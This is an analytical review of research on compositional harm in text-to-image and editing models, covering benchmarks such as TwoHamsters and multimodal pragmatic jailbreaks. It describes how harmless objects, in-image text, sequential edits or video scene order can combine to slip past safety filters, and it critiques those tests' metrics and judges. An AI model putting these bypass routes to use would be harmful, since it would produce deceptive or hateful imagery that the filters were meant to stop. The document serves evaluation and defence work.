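In 2021, Hafri and Firestone criticised the leading machine-vision systems for not explicitly representing structured relations between separate things. These systems already matched or beat people on popular tests of classifying objects and scenes, but Hafri and Firestone thought the systems lacked people's deeper understanding. They recommended building relations into the systems directly.

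That criticism no longer describes the best systems, since current vision-language models can answer questions about how objects relate. But Qwen3-VL-8B's good results on unsafe combinations of scene and request did not require representing who was doing what to whom.

People still appear to understand video better than machines do. Rybansky, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) report in *Primed for Action* that state-of-the-art machines struggle with naturalistic videos of actions, while people can recognise the actions from very small fragments. The videos come from Epic-Kitchens-100, a collection of kitchen footage. The comparison covers only action recognition, but a safety check that mistakes pouring for drinking will assess the wrong scene, however good its rules about alcohol are.

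A detector such as MiShield-8B can identify the objects in a picture correctly and still misjudge what they mean together. A single score for "harmful" or "harmless" does not distinguish this mistake from a failure to recognize what is happening in the picture.

Hafri and colleagues' photographs suggest a way to test separately whether a model can see who is doing what and whether it can judge if the scene is acceptable. Each of their ten actions appeared in four versions, with the man or the woman performing it and that person on the left or the right, so neither the people present nor their positions revealed who was acting. A safety benchmark could vary pictures of an adult, a child and a wine bottle in the same way, asking first who is handing the bottle to whom and then whether the picture is acceptable. A model that failed the first question would need better vision, while one that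 failed only the second would need better knowledge or clearer rules.

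## How generators combine concepts, and how often the result is harmful

Text-to-image models turn words into an arrangement of objects, and current ones can usually put two requested objects in the same picture. In the TwoHamsters tests, OpenAI's GPT-image-2 produced the harmful combination for 84% of the prompts. The study's design makes some of its other results look worse than they should, and the most quoted one, for a model called FLUX.1, is partly a product of that design.

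### From a sentence to a layout

Most of the models in the study are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, summarise the standard method. During training, developers blend a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture remains at step $t$. A neural network receives the noisy picture and its caption, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step.

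A text encoder first splits the prompt into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. Those numbers also depend on the surrounding words, so "powder" gets different numbers next to "syringe" than next to "mixing bowl". Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of freely downloadable models, used the encoder from CLIP, a program that measures how well a picture matches a text. That encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. Recent models often use a full language model or vision-language model instead. *Easier Painting than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes stronger encoders as an important source of recent gains.

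The encoded words influence the picture through a calculation called attention. For each region $i$ of the picture, the network computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every word $j$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

If a region scores 2 for "syringe" and 0 for both "powder" and "table", the weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%. The region then takes most of its information from "syringe" and begins to turn into a syringe. Regions also exchange information with each other, which helps keep lighting and perspective consistent.

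Many models then exaggerate the effect of the prompt. At each step the network predicts the noise once with the prompt, giving $\epsilon_p$, and once without it, giving $\epsilon_\varnothing$. The program combines the two:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + (1+w)(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

A larger $w$ makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Neither this formula nor the basic training objective includes any measure of how people will interpret the finished scene.

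The layout forms early. *Order Is Not Layout* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the TwoHamsters team) shows this using image models' tendency to put whatever the prompt mentions first on the left. The tendency probably arises because captioned pictures on the web follow the same order (89% and 87% of the time in two large collections). The researchers took 500 cases in which FLUX.1, an open model from 2024, showed this tendency, and swapped the order of the two things in the prompt while the picture was forming. A swap at the first step changed the layout in about a quarter of cases, but by the fifth step a swap changed it in only 1% to 2%.

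In another experiment, the group started with a neutral prompt such as "two people in a park" and switched to "a man and a woman in a park" at the second step. The two possible orders of the man and the woman then appeared at much more similar rates. The network seems to form the figures' positions before it forms the features that distinguish the man from the woman.

This suggests that much of a harmful arrangement is in place while the picture is still mostly noise and an image filter would have little to recognise. But the experiments tested only left and right positions, and some harmful details, such as the label on a bottle, may form later.

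Some generators work differently. Janus-Pro, one of the models in the TwoHamsters study, produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Li and colleagues class OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Nano Banana as unified models, which handle language and image generation in one system.

### What models still get wrong

Generators now handle simple combinations fairly reliably. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that scores on GenEval, a 2023 test with a few objects per picture, have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. Errors are much more common when a request depends on who does what or has many parts.

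Malakouti and Kovashka asked five models for pictures of ten actions in both the usual and the reversed direction, such as a cat chasing a mouse and a mouse chasing a cat. An automatic scorer rated how well each picture matched its prompt and the opposite prompt. For the reversed requests, pictures from DALL-E 3 scored 69% for matching the prompt and 85% for matching its opposite. The models could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is also rare, so Malakouti and Kovashka attribute the errors to the many training pictures of cats chasing mice. The scorer may have some of the same bias, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

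Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but later ones also mix up roles. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave models a picture of two figures and a prompt that assigned each an action. GPT-Image got 94% right when the prompt named the figures from left to right and 80% when it named them from right to left. Nano Banana fell from 96% to 92%. *MIBE* (2026), a test of pictures with several specified people, found that GPT-Image-1.5 and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 both did worst on interaction. Nano Banana sometimes left out an assigned action, or drew one person twice to show both actions.

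Models also struggle with directions given from an object's point of view. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,200 layouts twice, once as the viewer sees them and once from the position of an object in the scene. GPT-Image-2 got 68% right with the first description and 38% with the second, on which no model did better than 44%.

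In Li and colleagues' tests of crowded scenes, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 92% on prompts with about 25 objects but 83% on prompts with about 15 relations. On the 801 especially hard prompts in GenOlympiad, such as a compass whose needle points at the setting sun, it met every requirement only 24% of the time. Some of these failures happen because the generator doesn't work out what to draw. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 15% to 33%, although its results on spatial prompts did not improve.

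Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, argue that leading model designs cannot handle logical composition and that simply making models larger will not fix this. They found that models which handled negation, counting or spatial relations separately failed badly when a prompt combined them. However, the score of OpenAI's models on Gu and colleagues' viewer-based layouts rose from 33% with GPT-Image-1 to 68% with GPT-Image-2. Whatever caused that gain, the present limits are not a reliable safeguard.

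Role errors can also produce harmful images that nobody requested. If a user asks for a child handing a wine bottle to an adult and the model swaps the roles, the picture shows an adult giving a child alcohol. Other pairs, such as a syringe and white powder, have no roles to swap, and a model often only has to draw the two objects close together to make the image harmful.

### Building the TwoHamsters test

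Zhang and colleagues drew ten categories of risk from the content policies of OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta, and from earlier academic tests. They then reduced these to six by dropping risks too abstract to draw and merging categories that overlapped. Insults to a religion, for instance, had caused disputes over whether they were hate, harassment or humiliation.

| Category | Pairs |
|---|---|
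| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 |
| Violence and physical harm | 12 |
| Regulated goods and restricted activities | 9 |
| Societal harm and public crisis | 8 |
| Sexual exploitation and adult content | 5 |
| Harassment and defamation | 3 |

Experts had chosen these 51 pairs from a language model's suggestions. A second language model, Qwen-Flash, then wrote prompts in sets of three, with one for the combination and one for each concept alone. It was instructed to make the combined prompt convey the risk through how the two concepts interact, not merely list them. The combined prompts therefore test how often a model carries out a request written to suggest something harmful in ordinary words, and are a poor sample of everyday requests that happen to mention a syringe and some powder.

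This produced about 100,000 prompts, and the researchers cut them down in three stages:

1. They removed about 20,000 near-duplicates, using CLIP to measure how similar the prompts were.
2. They had FLUX.1 draw the remaining 80,000. A prompt stayed only if CLIP matched the picture to the intended concepts better than to any others, and the weakest 5% of matches in each group also went. This removed about 60,000.
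3. Three experts checked the surviving FLUX.1 pictures for the intended concepts and the intended safety status, working from thumbnails. LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model for moderation, then assessed the harmful combinations after being told what harm to consider, and the experts re-examined unclear or conflicting cases.

The result was 5,851 prompts for harmful combinations, an average of 115 per pair, and 11,702 prompts for single concepts. Zhang and colleagues added 500 harmless prompts with several concepts, and requests to merge or edit pictures. They give the total as 20,073, but the sets they list add up to 19,573.

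Ten text-only models then generated one image for each text prompt, using default settings and a fixed random seed. An automatic judge, MCCU-ViT, checked each image for the two concepts and for harm.

### Why the older models look safer

For each prompt $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the judge finds every requested concept in the picture and 0 otherwise, and let $u_i$ be 1 if it classes the picture as unsafe. With $N$ prompts for harmful combinations, the realisation rate $R$, defence rate $D$ and conditional defence rate $C$ are:

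$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i \qquad D = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i a_i \qquad C = 1 - \frac{\sum_i u_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

The share of prompts that end in the harmful combination equals the share that show both concepts, $R$, multiplied by the share of those pictures that are harmful, $1-C$. This gives an identity:

$$D = 1 - R\,(1 - C)$$

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, the defence rate is $1 - 0.4859 \times 0.8533$, or 58.5%. For FLUX.1 it is $1 - 0.9935 \times 0.9907$, or 1.57%.

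| Model | Realisation rate | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.59% | 58.54% | 14.67% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 47.97% | 58.71% | 13.93% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 61.24% | 44.81% | 9.88% |
| Janus-Pro | 74.00% | 30.83% | 6.52% |
| SDXL | 76.78% | 28.45% | 6.81% |
| PixArt-α | 82.54% | 21.47% | 4.87% |
| Playground 2.5 | 84.01% | 20.36% | 5.21% |
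| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.43% | 9.45% | 3.09% |
| CogView4 | 94.43% | 7.82% | 2.39% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.35% | 1.57% | 0.93% |

At these rates, Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided the harmful combination for about 3,425 of the 5,851 prompts. In roughly 3,008 of those cases, it failed to draw at least one of the concepts. The remaining 417 or so pictures showed both concepts and were harmless.

If Stable Diffusion 1.4 had drawn both concepts as often as FLUX.1 but kept its own conditional rate, its defence rate would have been 15.2%. Most of its 57-point lead over FLUX.1 would have disappeared.

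Even the conditional rate probably counts some poorly drawn images as successful defences. An image is included if both concepts appear, even if they don't interact as the prompt specified. If an older model puts the syringe at one end of the table and the powder at the other, the picture may pass as harmless. This could be one reason the conditional rate falls from 14.67% to 0.93% as the models improve.

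The defence rate also varies between pairs in the same category. Across the models, it was close to zero for flames with Notre-Dame cathedral but much higher for flames with a school. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the categories with higher defence rates contain more of the visible hazards that existing safety measures target, but that can't explain a difference within one category.

### What the design builds in

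FLUX.1's result is the least informative in the table because its pictures determined which prompts stayed in the test. If FLUX.1 left out a concept, the automatic screening was likely to remove the prompt. If it drew both concepts in a harmless scene, the experts were supposed to remove the prompt for failing to show the intended harm. This selection would produce FLUX.1's near-100% realisation rate and near-zero conditional defence rate. Those rates show that FLUX.1 can repeat its earlier results, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle the 60,000 prompts that the screening removed.

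The other nine models were not used to choose the prompts, so their results are more informative. However, prompts that suit FLUX.1 may also suit models with a similar design.

The automatic judge is another weak point. It consists of CLIP's unmodified image encoder and three small classifiers, one for each of the two concepts and one for safety. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifiers on TwoHamsters data and report over 98% accuracy for the concept classifiers. Three experts rated 500 TwoHamsters pictures on a five-point scale from safe to unsafe, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the judge's. The correlation was only 0.49 on 500 pictures from another collection, HarmfulCmb, whose combinations were not in the judge's training data.

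Based on the squared correlations, the two sets of ratings share about 69% of their variation in the first case and 24% in the second. Zhang and colleagues treat the second result as evidence that the judge has learned general signs of harm. It does show some ability to generalise, but agreement that low makes the judge a poor basis for comparing models on new combinations. The TwoHamsters results are less affected because they use pairs the judge was trained on.

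Even on those pairs, the classifier may be relying on a shortcut. Most of the harmless prompts in the data name one concept, while every harmful prompt names two, so a safety classifier trained on the resulting pictures could learn to label any picture with both concepts as harmful. It would then mislabel a picture of a nurse dissolving powdered medicine, and conditional defence rates would come out too low for every model. Testing it on pictures of the same pairs in harmless scenes would show how large this error is.

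### Does following instructions better lead to more harm?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models that follow instructions better are more exposed to compositional harm. Comparing realisation and defence rates can't establish this, because the defence rate is calculated partly from the realisation rate. Because the conditional rates are so low, the defence rate is little more than the share of pictures with something missing.

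The 500 harmless prompts with several concepts are a better test of ability. Among the ten models, those that drew more of these prompts correctly tended to have lower defence rates, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (−1 would be a perfectly reversed order). Janus-Pro is a strange exception. It drew the requested concepts for 74% of the harmful prompts but only 18% of the harmless ones, a gap that Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew them for 97% of the harmless prompts, yet the two models scored nearly the same on Li and colleagues' separate test of composition.

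The same automatic judge checked the harmless prompts, so scores from other research groups are useful too. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-image-2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image on a smaller set of 510 text prompts, ten per pair. The groups may have used different versions of some models, so the comparison is approximate.

| Model | Composition score (Li and colleagues) | Correct layouts, viewer's perspective (Gu and colleagues) | Defence rate (Zhang and colleagues) |
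|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 25.0 | – | 21.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 40.5 | 7.1% | 30.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 41.5 | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| FLUX.1 | 48.6 | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 78.0 | 17.4% | 23.5% |
| GPT-image-2 | – | 68.2% | 16.0% |

In these results, models that are better at composition do not consistently produce more harmful combinations. GPT-image-2 got about ten times as many layouts right as FLUX.1, yet it avoided the harmful combination more often. Of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, Qwen-Image had by far the best composition score and PixArt-α had the worst, but their defence rates were close. FLUX.1's built-in disadvantage explains part of this. GPT-image-2 may also have refused some requests, which would raise its defence rate.

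The claim does hold for the years when models went from often leaving out one of two objects to usually drawing both. After that, drawing simple pairs more reliably can raise the share of harmful results only a little. GPT-image-2 showed both concepts for 88% of the prompts, and 95.8% of those pictures were harmful. If it had drawn both every time and the same proportion had been harmful, the overall harmful share would have risen from 84% to 96%.

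The low conditional rates are the more worrying result. Qwen-Image's was 7.5%, so neither of these newer models often made a harmful combination harmless once it had drawn both concepts. The judge may exaggerate this, and the percentages depend on accepting all 51 pairs as harmful, but the data show no sign that newer models have solved the problem by themselves.

Better drawing could still increase other kinds of compositional harm. Current models often fail at pictures that depend on exact roles or on many objects in a particular arrangement. TwoHamsters measures only pairs, so it can't show how quickly those harms are becoming easier to produce.

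### Does the model represent the harm?

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that FLUX.1 represents a harmful combination differently from its harmless parts. They first made attention maps, which show the regions of a picture that draw most on each word. The maps located the individual concepts correctly but showed no separate pattern for the harmful relation between them.

This is weak evidence because an attention map can only be made for a word in the prompt. A request for a syringe and white powder contains no word for drug use, so the maps would highlight the syringe and the powder whether or not the network also represented their combined meaning.

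The researchers then used CLIP to turn pictures into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that should be similar for similar pictures. On a two-dimensional plot, harmful combinations lay near or between the groups of pictures showing their harmless parts, rather than in a separate harmful group. They were also close to texts naming the parts, but not necessarily to texts that described harm explicitly.

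This helps explain why a filter that compares pictures with a list of known harms can miss a syringe beside white powder. But it doesn't show that the embeddings lack the information needed to recognise the harm, because a picture of both objects should resemble pictures of each one, and a two-dimensional plot discards most of the detail in an embedding. MCCU-ViT uses CLIP's image encoder, and its safety ratings agreed fairly well with people's on familiar pairs, so a trained classifier can find a usable signal in CLIP's embeddings, even if that signal is sometimes just the presence of both objects.

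## Harm from a picture and the words written in it

A generator that can write text in its pictures can also make a harmful picture by combining harmless words with a harmless image. A sign, label or caption can change what the rest of the picture means. For example, the words "a glass every morning" on a bottle of bleach turn a picture of a household product into advice to drink it.

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how meaning depends on context. If a guest says "It's cold in here", the words describe the temperature, but the host may take them as a request to close the window. In a picture with writing in it, the scene provides the context for the words.

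A filter that scores words and scenes separately has trouble with false signs. Suppose one picture shows a fire exit and another shows a dead end, and each can have a sign reading "Exit" or "No exit". The sign is true and harmless in two of the four combinations, but in the other two it could send people the wrong way in a fire. These are crossing pairs, so no additive score can separate the harmful pictures from the harmless ones. Deception often works this way, since the same words can be true of one picture and false of another.

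### Five figures of speech

*Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of this kind of harm. It labels its test prompts with five figures of speech borrowed from research on political memes.

| Figure of speech | How it works | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor or simile | Likens one thing to another | A slot machine labelled "pension plan" |
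| Sarcasm | Mocks, or means the opposite of what the words say | A wheelchair user below a staircase, with a sign recommending exercise |
| Allusion | Refers to a known person, event or symbol | A wine bottle on a car seat, labelled "one for the road" |
| Hyperbole | Exaggerates | A jar of vitamins labelled "cures everything" |
| Comparison of people with animals | Gives people animal traits, or animals human ones | A queue outside a shop, labelled "sheep" |

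A prompt could have more than one label. Metaphor was the most common label in every category of harm, and Liu and colleagues found that it tended to produce harmful pictures most often, but the differences were small. On hate speech prompts, one model made harmful pictures for 70% of the metaphorical prompts and 67% of the sarcastic ones, and other models did so most often for sarcasm or for comparisons with animals.

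Subject matter made a bigger difference. The average harmful rate was 53% for prompts against immigrants but only 15% for political satire, probably because the models lacked the background knowledge to draw the satire properly.

### Nine models from 2023 and 2024

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to write the prompts, which were for images of a scene with a short text in it. The prompts covered 26 kinds of content that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. The researchers removed prompts in which the scene or the text was unsafe by itself, then kept the strongest tenth of each kind. That left 1,400 prompts: 500 for hate speech, 400 for physical harm, 300 for fraud and 200 for pornography.

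A few of the scenes that passed the screening as harmless show counterfeit money or an underground laboratory full of fake medicines, which would look suspicious even without a sign. These scenes are closer to explicit content than to compositional harm by the test of removing one element at a time.

The group ran the prompts on nine text-to-image models in use in 2023 and 2024. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each picture was harmful, and text-recognition software to check the spelling.

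| Model | Pictures judged harmful | Text partly correct | Text fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDalle | 69.1% | 48.4% | 2.5% |
| DALL-E 3 | 68.2% | 50.4% | 8.6% |
| Proteus | 62.9% | 31.4% | 0.2% |
| DeepFloyd | 59.1% | 37.0% | 0.2% |
| SDXL | 44.4% | 18.5% | 0.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 38.2% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| GlyphControl | 31.7% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 25.1% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7.4% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

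The two DALL-E figures leave out requests that OpenAI's filters blocked. Those filters let through 76.9% of the DALL-E 3 pictures, so about 52% of all requests to DALL-E 3 produced a harmful picture. That rate is still high, but lower than those for Proteus and DeepFloyd.

Liu and colleagues also tried 44 of the hate speech prompts on three online services, asking for two pictures per prompt. Midjourney rejected none of the prompts, Gen-2 rejected 4.5% and Leonardo.AI rejected 11.4%. The judge called 24.4% of Midjourney's pictures harmful, 36.9% of Gen-2's and 39.7% of Leonardo.AI's. By these figures, Gen-2 and Leonardo.AI each made 31 harmful pictures, even though Leonardo.AI rejected more prompts. Midjourney's lower rate may be weak evidence that it is safer, because Liu and colleagues suggest that the other two services were better at writing text.

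### Does better spelling cause more harm?

The models rank almost the same by harmful rate as by partly correct text, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Liu and colleagues conclude that the harm arises from the models' ability to write legibly. They attribute Safe Latent Diffusion's low harmful rate mainly to its poor spelling, although the model is designed to avoid inappropriate content.

Some of this correlation comes from the scoring rules, which required the judge to class any picture without clear text as safe. A model that can't produce clear text will therefore be rated safe whatever it draws. Comparing pictures from a single model is more informative. When DALL-E 3 spelled the text perfectly, 74% of its hate speech pictures were harmful, compared with 43% when the software scored the text as entirely wrong.

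For physical harm, however, the judge rated 81% of DALL-E 3's pictures harmful even when the text was entirely wrong. This high rate suggests that the judge sometimes rated a picture harmful because of its threatening scene alone, although misspelt text can still convey the message and the judge was instructed to overlook small errors.

Results from two newer models also complicate the link between correct spelling and harmful pictures. FLUX.1 spelled the full text correctly more often than Stable Diffusion 3 (17.0% against 10.5%) but made fewer harmful pictures (47.4% against 57.0%). OpenAI had updated GPT-4o by the time these two models were tested, so their figures are not comparable with those for the nine earlier models.

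The judge was unreliable. Its verdicts matched the researchers' hand labels on 74.3% of 482 pictures, half of them harmful, when guessing would have matched about 50%. It wrongly flagged 24.3% of the harmless ones. If it had made that error equally often for every model, no model could have scored below 24.3%, but Safe Latent Diffusion scored 7.4%. The error rate must therefore vary between models, and the table cannot easily be corrected for it. The broad gap between the best and worst models is probably real, but small differences mean little.

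To study how models learned to write text in pictures, Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 captioned pictures from LAION-400M, a large public training collection. In 25.2% of them, the picture contained text that matched its caption. Only 1.6% combined a picture and text in a harmful way. The group acknowledges that removing those examples would not solve the problem, since a model that can write any sign in any scene can produce harmful combinations that were absent from its training data.

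### A filter test that rewards doing nothing

To test prompt filters, Liu and colleagues made four harmless versions of each harmful prompt. Two kept only the scene or only the text, and the other two replaced one of them with something similar but harmless. One in five of the resulting 7,000 prompts was harmful, so a filter that passed every prompt would be right 80% of the time. Almost none of the real filters were more accurate than that.

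| Prompt filter | Hate speech | Physical harm | Fraud | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing everything | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Word lists | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 79.1% |
| Similarity to banned topics | 79.5% | 79.4% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Vicuna 7B (language model) | 78.0% | 78.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 (language model) | 72.8% | 72.8% | 74.5% | 77.3% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 80.3% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 76.8% |

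The best result, 80.3% on hate speech, means seven or eight more correct answers out of 2,500 than passing everything would give.

These scores show that the filters were poor, but not how many harmful prompts each one caught. If $r$ is a filter's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, its accuracy on this test is:

$$0.2\,r + 0.8\,(1-f) = 0.8 + 0.2\,r - 0.8\,f$$

A filter scores above 80% only if its recall is more than four times its false-positive rate. One that caught 60% of the harmful prompts and flagged 20% of the harmless ones would score 76%, less than a filter that flagged nothing. GPT-3.5's 72.8% on hate speech is consistent with catching no harmful prompts and flagging 9% of the harmless ones, or with catching all of them and flagging 34%.

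The test also counts a filter as wrong if it flags a picture of counterfeit money without the sign, although some operators would want to block such pictures.

Both the prompt filters and the image filters had access to the scene and the words, since the prompt contains both and so does the finished picture if the generator draws them properly. The image filters did slightly better. The best of them, Q16, scored 65.0% on hate speech, where passing everything would have scored 59.9%, but on fraud it scored only 1.3 points more than passing everything would have. The test used GPT-4o's verdicts as the correct answers, so the filters may have been penalised for some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

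Liu and colleagues then tried to improve the prompt filters by giving language models 14 worked examples and asking them to reason step by step or to split the question into smaller ones. Splitting the question raised Vicuna's accuracy from 61.3% to 73.9%, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, reached 71.0% at best. But Vicuna had scored 78% to 79% in the original test with only three examples. The longer instructions may have made it flag many more prompts, both harmful and harmless, but accuracy alone can't show whether this happened.

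A different filter, which worked on the generator's internal representations, scored 80.0% after training on examples of this kind of harm. If the mix of prompts was the same, a filter that blocked nothing would get the same score.

### What changed once generators could write

Image generators' poor spelling no longer offers much protection. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* described the company's new image generator as "reliably incorporating text into images". A year later, OpenAI listed dense text among the improvements in ChatGPT Images 2.0.

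CVTG-2K is a test with 2,000 prompts, each asking for two to five separate pieces of text in one picture. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports that its open model got 87.5% of the words right. Two months later, *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) reported 94.8% for another model, SenseNova-U1.5, in a comparison. If errors were independent, a model this accurate would write a four-word sign perfectly about 81% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' test, which used different prompts and scoring, DALL-E 3 got the whole text right in 8.6% of pictures.

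Image models are still weak at writing text in harder cases. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls this the weakest skill of nearly all the models it covers, and notes that accuracy falls as the number of separate texts rises. Accuracy also varies by language. On a test of long texts, GPT-Image-1 scored 0.956 out of 1 in one language and 0.619 in another. These problems affect full pages more than the short signs in Liu and colleagues' prompts.

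*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) argues that accurate text extends the risk of forgery from scenes to documents, which need only be convincing enough to pass a first check. In December 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reported that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false claims about European leaders. The harm is only partly compositional, since the claims are false wherever they appear. The newspaper's name and layout add a second deception by attributing the claims to a source that readers may trust.

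OpenAI also tests whether its image models can give dangerous help through text inside the pictures they make. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, its testers asked two models biology and cybersecurity questions and graded the written answers. Neither model reached OpenAI's threshold for high risk.

Offensive words are easier to detect because a filter can recognise them without understanding the scene. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) presents a test based on 437 such words, using software that checks for them in the finished picture. That software would not flag "a glass every morning" because the phrase contains no offensive words.

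### How often current generators produce the harm

Recent measurements of related harms used different prompts and scoring, so they can't show whether the 69% figure from 2024 has risen or fallen. In a very small test in *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (2026), attempts to recreate existing harmful memes succeeded in 33 of 52 cases, including all ten sarcastic ones. A safeguard based on how the memes were designed cut the total to three. Mou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CollageAttack*, found that current generators that write legibly can still produce pictures whose hateful meaning comes only from the text and scene together. Existing memes also remain difficult for filters. In a comparison in *SingGuard* (2026), no safety model scored above 0.87 out of 1 on a collection of hateful memes.

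The largest recent test used pictures that portray people as animals and don't rely on text. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) described 35 hateful scenes found on an internet forum, replacing the people with characters such as cats and rabbits. They gave the descriptions to eight current generators in English and Chinese, and human reviewers judged 99.1% of the resulting pictures hateful. GPT Image 2 produced pictures least often, for 66.6% of requests, but all of them were hateful. It produced pictures for 77.3% of the Chinese requests and 55.8% of the English ones, so its safeguards seem to work less well in Chinese.

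The scenes were already hateful when they showed people, so the animals disguise the target more than they create the insult. The reviewers had also seen material showing the human versions, so they may have recognised the hateful meaning more easily than someone who came across the picture online.

OpenAI reports a far lower figure for ChatGPT Images 2.0. Only 0.36% of its test prompts designed to produce hateful pictures ended in one reaching the user. However, OpenAI used its own prompts and tested the complete service, while Chu and colleagues accessed the model through the developer interface. OpenAI also relied on automatic labels, which it says may contain errors. If the labelling software missed a hateful combination of harmless elements, the prompt would count among the 82.7% that ended in pictures classed as safe.

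## Harm built up across input images, edits and video scenes

A user can also supply the parts of a harmful scene separately, as uploaded pictures, a series of edits or the scenes of a video, so that no single prompt describes the whole. In tests, open models produced harmful content less often from separate parts than from one written request. Some commercial services produced it more often from separate parts, probably because they refused more of the written requests.

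| Route | Example | What a check of each part receives | What could reveal the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging two pictures | A photograph of a child and one of a wine bottle | Two ordinary photographs and a request to combine them | The merged picture, or both photographs together |
| Adding an object | A photograph of white powder on a table, with a request to add a syringe | An ordinary photograph and the words "add a syringe" | The edited picture, or the photograph and request together |
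| A series of edits | A beach with a warning sign; one edit removes the sign and the next adds swimmers | One ordinary change at a time | The first and last pictures together, or the whole history |
| Video | Someone drinks several glasses of wine, then drives away | One ordinary scene at a time | The scenes in order |

In the merging and adding examples, the finished picture shows everything that makes it harmful, so a good enough image filter could catch it. The beach example is harder to catch because the final picture shows people swimming on a sunny day, and a filter would have to compare it with the original to detect that the warning was removed.

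The order of scenes can make a video harmful. A video of someone drinking wine and then driving home suggests drunk driving, but the same scenes in reverse order are harmless. A filter that checks each scene separately can't tell the two videos apart. Sound can have a similar effect. A silent clip of a child drinking from a cup is harmless, and so is a recording of a voice saying "it's a very good wine", but together they suggest that the child is drinking alcohol. Filters that check the frames and the sound separately would miss this.

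### Merging and editing the TwoHamsters pairs

Zhang and colleagues requested their 51 harmful pairs in three ways, with 510 cases for each method. They asked the model to generate the combination from a written prompt, to merge two pictures that each showed one concept, or to add one concept to a picture of the other. They tried the last method in both directions, so the syringe was sometimes in the original picture and sometimes added to it. Step1x, one of the three models, can edit pictures but can't merge them.

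| Model | Route | Realisation rate | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-2 | Text | 87.75% | 15.95% | 4.22% |
| GPT-image-2 | Merging | 86.48% | 33.20% | 22.76% |
| GPT-image-2 | Editing | 41.19% | 69.89% | 26.90% |
| Qwen-Image | Text | 82.73% | 23.45% | 7.47% |
| Qwen-Image | Merging | 53.92% | 59.41% | 24.72% |
| Qwen-Image | Editing | 41.41% | 70.99% | 29.94% |
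| Step1x | Text | 85.71% | 18.76% | 5.22% |
| Step1x | Editing | 47.61% | 65.92% | 28.42% |

GPT-image-2's defence rate of 69.89% overstates how safe its editing is, because most of the edits counted as defended lacked at least one of the two concepts. Of every 100 edits, about 59 lacked a concept, 30 were harmful, and 11 showed both concepts harmlessly. If the edits had shown both concepts as often as the images made from text did, and the same share of edits with both concepts had been harmful, the defence rate would have been about 36%.

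Refusals would be a real defence, but they are probably not the main reason concepts were missing. Qwen-Image and Step1x showed both concepts about as rarely when Zhang and colleagues ran them on their own machines, without a commercial service's filters. General weakness at editing is only part of the explanation, since GPT-image-2 showed the requested concepts in 82% of harmless edits. The harmful pairs may be harder to fit into an existing picture, or the automatic judge may miss small additions.

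Judging by the conditional rates, merging and editing seem somewhat safer than text prompts even when both concepts appear in the picture, possibly because the requests are vaguer. The written prompts spelled out a harmful interaction, but an editing request asks only for an addition. A model that adds a syringe at the far end of the table has done what the user asked. Even so, about three quarters of the merged and edited pictures with both concepts were harmful. The small difference between merging and editing for GPT-image-2 could be chance, because the editing figure is based on only about 210 pictures.

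In these results, the automatic judge also classed roughly a quarter of the pictures with both concepts as harmless, so it doesn't label every such picture as harmful.

### The same harm requested in four ways

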